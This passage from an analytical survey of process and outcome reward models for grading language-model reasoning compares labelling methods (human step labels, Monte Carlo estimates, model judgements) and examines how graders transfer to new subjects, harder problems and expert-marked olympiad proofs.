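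The PRM still missed subtle mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. A solution counted five favourable outcomes, one for each colour. But Bob has two balls of the colour he received and can return either, so there are ten. The PRM accepted the solution's answer of 1/6, although the correct answer is 1/3.

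The large experiment doesn't prove that step labels caused the improvement. The ORM had learned from ten times as many solutions, sampled at random, while the PRM had learned from solutions chosen to fool it. The ORM's labels also counted flawed solutions with right answers as correct. To separate these effects, Lightman and colleagues trained small models on identical sets of solutions and varied only the labels. People couldn't have labelled that many solutions, so the large PRM labelled them instead. One group of small models learned from its step labels, another from a single label per solution, which was positive only if the large PRM accepted every step, and a third from the answer key.

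With 500 samples to choose from, the models trained on step labels did best at every dataset size, followed by those trained on the large PRM's outcome labels and then those trained on the answer key. Step labels thus help both by removing the false positives that an answer key lets through and by showing where a wrong solution fails. As a rough illustration, if 5% of solutions to a hard problem are correct, learning that one more is wrong conveys only 0.07 bits of information. Learning which of its ten steps failed first conveys another 3.3 bits if all are equally likely. The main weakness of this experiment is that the labels came from a PRM, and another PRM may learn to imitate these more easily than human labels.

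The same arrangement let Lightman and colleagues test ways of choosing which solutions to label. They used a small PRM to score 1,000 solutions per problem, then filled 80% of the training set with the highest-scoring solutions that had wrong answers and the rest with the highest-scoring solutions that remained. By comparing the slopes of two fitted lines, they estimate that this was 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions chosen at random, though the result for the largest set fell slightly below its line. They also tried retraining the small PRM along the way, as they had when collecting the human labels, but this was unstable and brought no further gain.

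Lightman and colleagues attribute the near tie on GSM8K to the amount of labelling. In their small experiments, a few step labels also performed about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels did better only when there were more of them. The problems may also have mattered. Wang and colleagues saw a larger advantage for their PRM on MATH than on GSM8K and point out that GSM8K solutions have fewer steps, which makes an ORM's task easier.

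### Monte Carlo labels and the answer key

Few developers can pay for 800,000 human labels, so the usual substitute is the Monte Carlo estimate, which checks sampled continuations against the answer key. This check would be useless on a problem that begins "show that", because every continuation can end with the required statement, however bad the argument, and every step would then be labelled 1. A learned grader could judge the continuations instead, but its errors would enter the labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also notes that the method needs no annotators but still depends on the final answer. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes an alternative that also requires the right answer but samples no continuations. It measures how far each step shifts a model's probabilities towards the right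 answer and away from a wrong one, which saves over 80% of the time and computation.

Wang and colleagues checked their automatic labels against their own judgement of 160 steps from GSM8K. With four continuations per step, 86% of the hard labels, which accept a step if any continuation succeeds, were correct. Adding more continuations lowered the accuracy, which they attributed to more wrong steps being accepted. If each continuation from a wrong step has a 10% chance of succeeding, at least one of four succeeds 34% of the time, and at least one of eight 57%. Requiring more than one success would reduce these errors but would also reject correct steps on problems the model rarely solves.

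### People, models and Monte Carlo estimates compared

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team compared three sources of step labels by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each. The human labels came from PRM800K. For the other two, they labelled 860,000 solutions by Qwen models twice, once with Monte Carlo estimates and once by asking a larger language model to judge each step.

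They tested the resulting PRMs with best-of-8 on seven sets of problems, scored against the answer key, and on *ProcessBench* (2024), a collection of 3,400 solutions in which human experts had marked the first wrong step, if there was one. On ProcessBench, a model has to find that step or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a model that accepts every solution scores 0.

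| Source of step labels | Solutions | Right answers, best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimates | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judgements by a language model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three kinds of labels ranked in opposite orders on the two tests. Human labels were by far the best for locating errors, despite the smaller dataset, and the worst for choosing among eight solutions. A PRM trained on the older Monte Carlo labels from *Math-Shepherd* did worse than all three on both tests, scoring 28.9 for locating errors and 64.3% for choosing solutions. At choosing solutions, all of the PRMs did worse than majority voting, which got 66.2% right.

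Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how best-of-8 is marked. A solution with a right answer gets full credit even if it contains a wrong step, and such solutions are common on hard problems. Among the *ProcessBench* solutions with right answers, the share containing a wrong step rises from 3.5% on GSM8K to 18.8% on MATH, and to 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of olympiad problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A PRM that detects these steps marks the solutions down and may choose one with a wrong answer instead, so it can score lower on best-of-8 than a PRM that misses them.

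The effect could be large in principle. Suppose one grader chooses solutions with the right answer for 80 of 100 hard problems, but half of those solutions contain a wrong step. A second grader chooses solutions with the right answer for only 70, but just a tenth of those contain a wrong step. The first grader scores higher against the answer key, but it chooses 40 sound solutions and the second chooses 63.

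There is good evidence that Monte Carlo labels make PRMs tolerant in this way. On the flawed solutions with right answers from the two olympiad sets, the PRM trained on human labels located about 30% of the errors. The same model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels located 4% on one set and 1% on the other. Zhang and colleagues also found that four of the other published PRMs they examined gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. These PRMs therefore work partly like ORMs. Monte Carlo labels encourage this because they measure the chance of eventual success. Choosing solutions by the last score alone worked better than using the product of all scores for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, but worse for those trained on human or model judgements.

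This explanation accounts less well for the best-of-8 ranking, though. The gap between Monte Carlo and human labels is only one point, and most of it comes from one problem set, Minerva Math, where Monte Carlo labels gave 41.9% and human labels 37.1%. On the other six sets, the average gap is 0.4 points. If right answers reached through flawed reasoning were responsible, human labels should have lost most on hard problems, but on OlympiadBench they were slightly ahead, with 44.0% against 43.6%. Another possible explanation is that different models wrote the labelled solutions. GPT-4 wrote those in PRM800K, while the Monte Carlo labels were attached to solutions by Qwen models, like the ones in the test. Wang and colleagues suggested the same cause, along with the amount of data, when their automatic labels beat PRM800K in choosing solutions by other open models.

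A PRM can also do well on both tests. Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions where the Monte Carlo estimate and the language model agreed on where the error was. In their comparison, this filter discarded about 60% of the data, and a PRM trained on the rest located errors about as well as one trained on the full set of model judgements. Their final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on 1.5 million solutions filtered this way, reached 67.6% on best-of-8, above majority voting, and 73.5 on *ProcessBench*. They trained it without human step labels, but the Monte Carlo half of the filter depends on an answer key.

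### Do right answers bring sound reasoning?

Right answers reached by flawed reasoning matter for training as well as for marking these tests, because much current training rewards only the final answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, examined how such training affects a model's written reasoning. They trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzles and other tasks with automatic checkers, and measured two properties of the reasoning before and after training.

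The first is whether the model uses its reasoning. Yu and colleagues cut the reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, forced the model to answer at once, and recorded the probability $p_k$ of the answer it had originally given. Their measure is

$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the two probabilities differ. If the model is already sure of its answer before it writes any reasoning, every $p_k$ is close to $p_T$ and the result is near 0. The other property is whether the reasoning is sufficient. A separate language model reads it with the final answer removed, once with the question and once without, and the reasoning counts as sufficient if the reader reaches the same answer both times.

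For the main model, which has 3 billion parameters, use of the reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where training improved accuracy by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well, so the reasoning had probably contributed little. Neither measure shows whether the steps are correct, and larger models on harder problems may depend more on what they write. Still, the results fit the face-mask example, in which training didn't reward the model for fixing a sentence that had no effect on the answer.

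Yu and colleagues also tested two remedies, and both raised the two measures. The first was to train the model briefly to imitate good solutions before reinforcement learning. The second was to add the measures to the reward, which requires no example solutions and preserved the gain in accuracy.

### Training with fewer step labels

Since an ORM has been found to learn something about steps, researchers have tried to learn more about steps from outcome labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a generative grader to write a verdict on every step and then one on the whole solution. Only the final verdict earns a reward. A grader that checks the steps carefully should predict the outcome better, so training should favour careful checking. This depends on sound steps and right answers going together, which is often not the case on Omni-MATH.

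Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, combine the two kinds of labels. Their PRM estimates two probabilities for each step: $\alpha_t$, that the step breaks a sound argument, and $\beta_t$, that it repairs a broken one. The probability $p_t$ that the argument is sound after step $t$ is then

$$p_t=p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)+(1-p_{t-1})\beta_t.$$

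If an argument is sound with probability 0.95, and the next step has a chance $\alpha=0.6$ of breaking a sound argument and $\beta=0.1$ of repairing a broken one, the probability falls to 0.385. If the solver then notices and corrects the mistake, so that $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.8$, the probability rises to 0.86. Because each value depends on the one before, a label on the final result also trains the estimates for earlier steps. A model can't learn repair directly from PRM800K, because the dataset's labels mostly stop at the first error.

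Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K and three times as many solutions with outcome labels. They then removed each kind of label in turn:

| Labels used | Right answers, best-of-N | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Step labels only | 72.0% | 58.3 |
| Outcome labels only | 74.2% | 56.2 |
| Both | 74.4% | 65.8 |

Outcome labels alone were almost enough for choosing right answers, and adding step labels mainly helped with detecting errors. This resembles the reversal that Zhang and colleagues found. But outcome labels alone were nearly as good for detecting errors as this small set of step labels alone, much as Uesato and colleagues would have predicted. The outcome labels were unusually clean because a language model had filtered out doubtful cases.

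Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, train a PRM without step labels or answer keys. They insert a plus sign after each step before a proposed first error and a minus sign after the step with the error, then use a language model to calculate the probability of these marks. They put several marked solutions in the same text, so that each serves as context for the next. The PRM learns to propose the error positions that make the marks most probable. The method needed one correction, because the language model assigned the marks a high probability whenever they placed the error at the same position in every solution, even if that was wrong.

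This PRM averaged about 48 over the four parts of *ProcessBench*, compared with 37 for the same language model judging each solution separately. Zhang and colleagues scored higher, 56.5, with human labels and a smaller model. On best-of-8, this PRM averaged 60.1% correct over three sets of problems, and a PRM trained on human labels for the same solutions averaged 60.0%. Eight other PRMs scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, while always picking a right answer when one existed would have given 69.1%. Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that finding the exact error matters little for choosing solutions. It is equally plausible that best-of-8 with a strong policy barely distinguishes these graders. On Minerva Math alone, the standard deviation between repeated runs was as high as 2.2 points, larger than the 0.8-point range of the PRMs' averages.

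### What depended on the answer key

Lightman and colleagues used the answer key both to mark solutions and to find convincing wrong ones for people to label. Without an answer key, there is no easy way to tell which high-scoring proofs are wrong, so the 2.6-fold reduction in labels needed may not be achievable where labels are most expensive.

Majority voting also needs short answers that a program can compare. Several PRMs failed to beat it, which is evidence against using them in mathematics with numerical answers, but weaker evidence against using them for proofs, where the alternative may be to accept a single solution unchecked. Gan and colleagues report that single solutions to MATH-500 problems were right 64.4% of the time, averaged across six policies. Choosing among solutions with an ordinary PRM, trained on a fifth of PRM800K, raised this to 69.1%.

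The quality of the human labels is the hardest thing to carry over to problems that no program can check. The GSM8K annotators saw a reference solution, and the PRM800K annotators saw the final answer, which Lightman and colleagues provided because it sometimes helped people resolve their own misunderstandings. Neither experiment measured how well the annotators would have done without this help. Even with it, agreement among the GSM8K annotators depended heavily on the kind of solution. In the training data, where wrong answers were common, pairs of annotators agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.915, though the researchers had already removed the least consistent annotators. When all the solutions had right answers and annotators judged whether the reasoning was sound, kappa fell to 0.34. Uesato and colleagues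 note that a wrong answer usually follows from a fairly clear mistake, while flaws behind a right answer are subtler. Someone marking a proof almost always faces the subtler kind, because nearly every attempt ends with the statement to be proved.

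## Tests on new subjects and harder problems

The work that a reward model trained on mathematics has to grade can differ from its training data in three ways. The subject may change, for example from algebra to contract law, so the reward model needs facts and conventions that its training labels never covered. The problems may get harder, which makes errors subtler and correct solutions rarer. Or a different model may write the solutions, with its own style, length and typical mistakes. These changes often occur together, because developers tend to give hard problems to a stronger model, and most experiments change more than one of them at once.

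### Exams close to the training problems

Lightman and colleagues tested their two large reward models on recent AP exams, which American school pupils take for university credit, and on the AMC mathematics competitions. GPT-4 can't have memorised the questions, because they came out after its pretraining data was compiled. Each reward model chose among 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
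|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

Lightman and colleagues give the total as 224, but the four exams add up to 234. The PRM scored highest on every exam, while the ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams. The evidence that the PRM's advantage carries over to new subjects is weaker than it appears from the bottom row, because 17 of the roughly 27 questions by which it beat majority voting came from the AMC, which is competition mathematics like the training problems. In physics and chemistry together, the PRM got 87 of 105 questions right and majority voting got 80. Lightman and colleagues describe the shift as modest.

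Uesato and colleagues had found almost no benefit on what looks like an even closer subject. They tested models trained on GSM8K word problems on 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, leaving out those with diagrams. Majority voting got 67.6% wrong, the ORM 65.4% and the PRM 67.7%. The same ORM had cut the error rate by a third on GSM8K, but here it got only about 14 more problems right than majority voting, and the kind of supervision made no visible difference. The policy was also outside its training data and solved only a third of the problems, so the test can't show how much of the failure was due to the graders. GPT-4 was a much stronger starting point for a grader, which probably explains more of the difference between the two experiments than the distance between the subjects does.

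### Fourteen university subjects

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *VersaPRM*, using MMLU-Pro, a set of university-level multiple-choice questions. They drew 150 questions from each of its 14 subjects and discarded 41 duplicates. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote the solutions. They chose answers by weighted voting, which adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Uesato and colleagues had used the same method on GSM8K. The table gives the gain over majority voting, in percentage points, with 16 solutions per question. One of the two PRMs was trained on the Monte Carlo labels of *Math-Shepherd*, and the other, according to Zeng and colleagues, was trained on PRM800K.

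| Subject | Majority vote | Gain with *Math-Shepherd* PRM | Gain with PRM800K PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Psychology | 61.6% | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.3 |

The gains are real in mathematics and the sciences that use it, but close to zero elsewhere. In history, the gain of 0.2 points amounts to less than one question. Weighted voting can also make a poor PRM look better than it is. If every solution gets the same score, the result is the majority vote, so a PRM with no information would show a gain of zero. Even an informative PRM changes the result only if it scores the minority answer's solutions sufficiently higher. If nine solutions give one answer and seven give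 another, the seven need scores about 1.3 times as high on average. Best-of-N exposes a poor PRM more clearly because it selects a solution by score alone. Under best-of-N, the published mathematics PRMs failed to beat majority voting even in the group of subjects closest to mathematics.

To address this, Zeng and colleagues trained a PRM, VersaPRM, on more subjects. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write solutions to 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions, and a larger model marked the first bad step, if any, in each solution. This produced 84,098 labelled solutions. VersaPRM beat the mathematics PRMs in all 14 subjects. In law, the researchers report a gain of 7.9% over majority voting, compared with 1.3% for the PRM800K model (the smaller figure in the table is for 16 solutions per question).

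This is evidence that covering a subject in the labels helps on that subject, but it doesn't show transfer to subjects the labels leave out. The training and test questions came from the same benchmark, and the same model wrote the solutions to both. The labelling model also saw the correct answers. When Zeng and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 83% of its "sound" verdicts and 70% of its "flawed" ones. When they removed both the correct answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from its instructions, agreement on the sound solutions fell to 7%. Since they removed both at once, it isn't clear which mattered more, but there would be no correct answer to give the model for a legal question without a known answer.

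*ContextPRM* (2025) tries to avoid the need for labels in every subject. It trains a PRM to judge whether each step follows coherently from its context, on the theory that logical flow is common to all subjects while correctness depends on specific knowledge. Models trained this way on a single subject generalised well to the others. However, this approach can miss errors that don't disrupt the logical flow, such as when a solution misstates the deadline for filing a claim and then applies the wrong deadline consistently.

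### Step labels lose their advantage

Lightman and colleagues had made a strong case for step labels in mathematics. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked whether that case holds in other subjects. They trained four reward models under the same conditions. Two were classifiers, an ORM and a PRM, and two were generative graders, one judging the whole solution and the other judging each step. They used PRM800K for mathematics and the data from *VersaPRM* for the 14 subjects.

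In mathematics, the classifier PRM beat the classifier ORM, as expected, and the generative graders beat both. Across the 14 subjects, the two classifiers performed about equally. The generative grader that judged whole solutions was the best of the four, and the one that judged steps was the worst.

Noisy labels are one likely cause. A language model supplied all the labels in the multi-subject data, and when Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the labels in PRM800K, the classifier PRM's performance fell quickly. The comparison suggests that a developer who can't afford step labels from lawyers or doctors should collect verdicts on whole solutions instead. Because the labels came from a model, it doesn't show how a PRM would do with step labels from those experts.

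The generative graders also needed less data. When Lee and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single subject, the classifiers did much worse than when trained on all 14 subjects, while the generative graders did only slightly worse and sometimes better. The generative graders also beat the classifiers on medical exam questions from MedQA and legal exam questions from LEXam. Health and law were among the training subjects, so these tests mainly changed the source of the questions. The results cover only two of the five models that wrote solutions, because Lee and colleagues left out the other three for performing badly even compared with random guessing. The generative grader of whole solutions also took 0.057 seconds per solution, more than 100 times as long as the classifiers, which took 0.0005 seconds.

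### From easy problems to hard ones

Difficulty matters because people can often label easy problems reliably but not the hard ones where they most want help. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, simulated this situation with MATH, whose problems are graded by difficulty from 1 to 5. They trained both the policy and the reward models on levels 1 to 3, then tested them on all levels of MATH-500. None of these problems is hard by current standards, but levels 4 and 5 were well beyond the models used.

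The graders carried over well when used to choose among solutions. Weighted voting beat majority voting, and by a larger margin on levels 4 and 5 than on the easier ones. The best result across all levels was 52.5%, using a 34-billion-parameter policy, 1,024 samples and a grader trained on both step and outcome labels. Majority voting over 256 samples reached at most 46.0% for policies of that size trained on easy problems. Plain best-of-N was less effective than weighted voting, which Sun and colleagues attribute to their models' weakness on such difficult problems.

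They found the same pattern in programming. An ORM trained only on introductory problems from APPS, a set of coding tasks, chose one of 16 programs that a 34-billion-parameter model had written for each problem. On interview-level problems, the chosen program passed all tests 10.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% for a single sample. At least one of the 16 programs was correct for 18.3% of these problems, so the ORM chose a correct program in a little more than half of the cases where there was one. It did so in about two thirds of such cases on introductory problems, but in only three of eight on competition problems.

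Sun and colleagues then used a PRM trained on easy problems as a reward in reinforcement learning, where it can score attempts at hard problems whose answers are withheld. They ran the experiment with two sources of training data, PRM800K and MetaMath. MetaMath is a collection of solutions by ChatGPT, which they paired with automatic step labels.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter policy | PRM800K: easy | PRM800K: hard | MetaMath: easy | MetaMath: hard |
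|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 28.2% | 12.2% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Then rewarding right answers, easy problems only | 42.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| Then rewarding right answers, all problems | 42.0% | 10.7% | 50.8% | 13.4% |
| Then rewarding PRM scores on all problems, plus right answers on easy ones | 45.4% | 14.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The last row is the best in every column, and the overall accuracy of 34.0% with MetaMath was higher than the best earlier result from a model trained on all levels. But nearly all of the improvement is on easy problems. With PRM800K, the whole procedure raised the number of hard problems solved from 32 to 39, out of the 262 in MATH-500 at levels 4 and 5. With either source of data, adding the PRM and the hard problems led to only two more hard problems solved than rewarding right answers on easy problems alone. Differences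 that small are weak evidence, because supplying the true answers to the hard problems lowered accuracy on them in the same experiment. With a training method that learns from pairs of better and worse solutions, adding hard problems scored by the PRM reduced accuracy on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%.

Sun and colleagues also decided when to stop training by measuring accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels, so answers to hard problems provided a little hidden supervision. Their evidence supports using a grader trained on easy problems to choose among solutions to harder ones, but it is weak evidence that such a grader can teach a policy to solve harder problems.

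Later work has added related evidence but has not repeated the experiment. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared ThinkPRM, a generative step grader, with a classifier built on the same language model. ThinkPRM's advantage was mainly on harder problems (MATH levels 3 to 5). Both graders had learned from labels at all levels, so the comparison shows which type handles hard problems better, but not whether training on easy problems is enough.

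### New writers and longer solutions

Most of these tests also changed, to some extent, which model wrote the solutions. Sun and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter grader still improved the choices for a 34-billion-parameter policy, which is encouraging for grading models stronger than the grader. Lee and colleagues trained graders on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on solutions by four other models, including the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The generative grader of whole solutions remained the best overall.

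Reinforcement learning can also change a familiar policy's style enough that it writes like a different model. Sun and colleagues print two solutions to a problem that asks for the surface area, in square inches, of a cube with a volume of one cubic foot. The policy explained its reasoning in full sentences before training, but afterwards it wrote short lines, most of them beginning with "So". Neither solution converts feet to inches, so both give 6 instead of 864.

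The biggest change in recent years to the models that write solutions is that some now reason at length, try several approaches and correct themselves. Zeng and colleagues tested VersaPRM on law solutions from one of these models, DeepSeek-R1, with 16 solutions per question. VersaPRM did slightly better than majority voting and also did better than the mathematics PRM. Zeng and colleagues call the result preliminary, and it covers only law.

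Long solutions are especially hard for graders that judge each step. Suppose a PRM wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of each other, and rejects a solution if any step fails. It then accepts 82% of correct solutions with ten steps but only 13% of those with a hundred. Lee and colleagues prove a more general version. A PRM's expected squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays below a fixed limit. That limit depends on an assumption about the variance of the ORM's errors, so their measurements are more persuasive than the theorem. On MMLU-Pro solutions of one to 162 steps, both PRMs' accuracy fell considerably relative to the ORMs' as the solutions got longer.

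Part of this comes from how the training data was filtered. Lee and colleagues trained their generative PRM only on analyses whose verdicts matched the step labels. Long solutions offer more chances for a mismatch, so the filter removed many of them, and the PRM learned mostly from short ones. It did worst in the subjects where the filter changed the range of lengths most. But loosening the filter didn't improve the results, so this explanation is incomplete.

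Lee and colleagues also report that PRMs do badly on solutions that contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer, which they regard as cases where the solver recovered. About 15% of *ProcessBench* solutions are of this kind. Rejecting one is not always a failure. A solver who writes 7 × 8 = 54, notices the slip and continues with 56 deserves a high score, but one who reaches the right answer only because a second mistake cancels the first does not. The test counts both as correct, whereas Zhang and colleagues from the Qwen team had treated such solutions as flawed. A useful grader of proofs by models that revise their own work would have to judge the argument that remains after the corrections.

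### Recognising errors or recognising familiar work

A grader that succeeds on new problems may have learned to recognise errors in general, or the new problems may resemble the old ones. The results by subject mostly support the second explanation. Mathematics PRMs helped in physics and chemistry, where solutions contain the same kind of calculation, but barely helped in history or philosophy. Levels 4 and 5 of MATH likewise share their topics and notation with levels 1 to 3.

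Similarity in format alone can't explain all the results. Zeng and colleagues trained two PRMs on equal-sized subsets of their data, one with only mathematics questions and the other with a random mixture of subjects. Both subsets had the same question format and the same writer. The PRM trained on the mixture did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it, so varying the subjects helped more than adding mathematics questions.

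Some evidence also suggests that graders use the reasoning. When Lee and colleagues replaced every step except the last with steps from other solutions, the accuracy of ORMs dropped sharply, and more for the larger models. It would have changed little if the ORMs had merely memorised which answers go with which questions. The test is crude, because accuracy would also drop if a grader only detected that the steps no longer belonged together.

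*Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) sorted solutions into four groups by whether the reasoning and the answer were right. The scores of two PRMs, one trained on PRM800K, followed the answer much more closely than the reasoning. Solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning scored about as high as fully correct ones, and solutions with right reasoning but a wrong answer scored about as low as those that got both wrong. A PRM like this may do well on new problems because it can identify the right answer, which doesn't help it grade a proof.

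A purer test is to train on logic alone. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, generated chains of deductions that a symbolic prover had verified. They changed one step so that it no longer followed, recomputed the later steps from the false result, and translated everything into ordinary language. This gives the position of the first error without human labels, and the data contain no mathematics. They then trained a PRM on these chains and tested it on *ProcessBench*. Its average F1 score was 4.1 before training, 10.0 after 5,000 examples and 19.2 after 20,000.

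The final score is low, although the steady rise looks like transfer. Zhang and colleagues reached 56.5 with human labels on mathematics, though they started from a different model. A grader that accepted 30% of solutions at random, and marked a random step in the rest, would score 15 on seven-step solutions, which is higher than 4.1. Much of the increase could therefore come from learning to give usable verdicts at all. Chi and Wang call the signal "weak but nontrivial" and acknowledge that their error templates may miss many of the errors that language models make.

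Transfer from mathematics to logic looks better. Chi and Wang also had graders choose among eight answers that a Qwen model gave to each logic question. The untrained Qwen grader averaged 56.7%, and the same model trained on their logic data averaged 61.5%. Two published versions of Qwen adapted to mathematics did almost as well without the logic data, at 61.0% and 60.1%.

The results of Khalifa and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the language model could already find errors before this training. ThinkPRM learned from only 1,000 written analyses, checked against about 8,000 step labels from PRM800K, while the classifier learned from all 712,000 labels. ThinkPRM still did 8 points better on 86 physics questions from GPQA (about seven questions) and 4.5 points better on 200 programming problems. The classifier's accuracy in physics dropped when the number of samples rose to 32,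 as happens when a grader overrates a few solutions in an unfamiliar subject.

ThinkPRM can't have learned any physics from a thousand analyses of mathematics. Before that training, the same language models often failed as graders because they got stuck repeating themselves, tried to solve the problem themselves or never gave a verdict, and the training largely fixed this. Zeng and colleagues found that a multi-subject PRM built on a Qwen model specialised in mathematics did worse than one built on a general Llama model, which they blame on the Qwen model's limited knowledge of other subjects. The choice of underlying model may therefore matter as much as the labels in a new field. A developer would still need some expert-marked solutions from that field to check whether the grader works there.

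## Graders trained on expert-marked proofs

Written proofs are the most direct test of a learned grader in mathematics. In many of the experiments described so far, a grader could do well by recognising the right answer, even if it misjudged the reasoning. A proof task states its conclusion, so the grader has to judge the argument. Experts agree about most such arguments, so researchers can use their marks as a fairly reliable standard for evaluating the grader.

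A right answer is a poor guide to whether the proof is valid. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) found that requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%, although the two had similar scores on answers alone. Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect proofs included a statement that the model was stuck, and o3 wrote 109 of those.

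### How far experts agree

The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 problems, most of them from school olympiads. Thirteen judges marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave a reason. All of them had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it. They marked 43% of the proofs correct. The judges had a reference solution where one existed, and partway through they also began to see a list of possible flaws written by a language model, o4-mini. These lists could have pulled their verdicts towards o4-mini's, but the judges and the model agreed about as often before the change as after it.

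Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-p)^2+p^2=0.904,$$

which gives $p\approx5\%$. The independence assumption is doubtful, because most disagreements came from errors that one judge had overlooked, and an error that is easy to overlook may escape both. Suppose that 4% of the proofs mislead every judge and that judges err independently on 5.3% of the rest. They would still agree 90.4% of the time, but each would be wrong about 9% of the time.

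In the NVIDIA study *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) treat 90.4% as the accuracy of the labels and conclude that the corpus is too noisy to test strong graders. But 90.4% is how often two judges agreed, not how often the labels are right. If each judge is right 95% of the time, a perfect grader would match the labels 95% of the time. GPT-5, the best model that Dekoninck and colleagues tested, matched 90.8% of the labels when they took the majority of five verdicts, which is about as often as a second judge would. The test can therefore still measure some improvement over GPT-5, but not much.

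Experts find it harder to agree on finer marks. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, built the ProofBench dataset by having five experts mark 435 proofs from 0 to 7, the scale used at the IMO. Where more than one expert marked a proof, their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, report that two experts marking 48 flawed solutions were within a point of each other 85% of the time, but gave exactly the same mark only 58% of the time.

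### What training on the labels adds

Dekoninck and colleagues used the corpus to train an open model with 8 billion parameters as a generative grader. During training, the model wrote an analysis of each of 1,733 proofs and earned a reward when its verdict matched the human one. They then tested it on 292 proofs of other problems. Training raised its accuracy on a single pass from 70.7% to 83.8%. Taking the majority verdict of five passes raised the trained model's accuracy to 88.1%, the same as Gemini-2.5-Pro, while the original model reached 71.3% with five passes. Rejecting every proof would have scored 63%, because 185 of the 292 were wrong.

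Most of the gain disappeared on less familiar material. In an appendix, Dekoninck and colleagues report a test on 560 proofs from the Putnam, a competition for American undergraduates that was almost absent from the training data. The trained grader scored 75.0% on a single pass and the untrained one 72.1%. The difference of 2.9 points is smaller than the margin of error of about 3.6 points on each figure, and much smaller than the 13 points gained on olympiad proofs, though they call it a notable improvement. The change of material also affected graders not trained on the corpus, with Gemini-2.5-Pro falling from 85% to 71%.

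Expert labels are expensive, so in *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models do most of the marking and used people to check the models. They divided the proofs into slices by problem source, writer and method of writing. In one method, a model filled in steps cut from a reference solution, which produced errors much like a human's. Three models gave five verdicts on each proof, and the researchers kept only proofs with unanimous verdicts. People then checked a sample from each slice in three rounds, and the researchers discarded the whole slice if agreement with the models fell below 75% in the first round, 80% in the second or 90% in the third.

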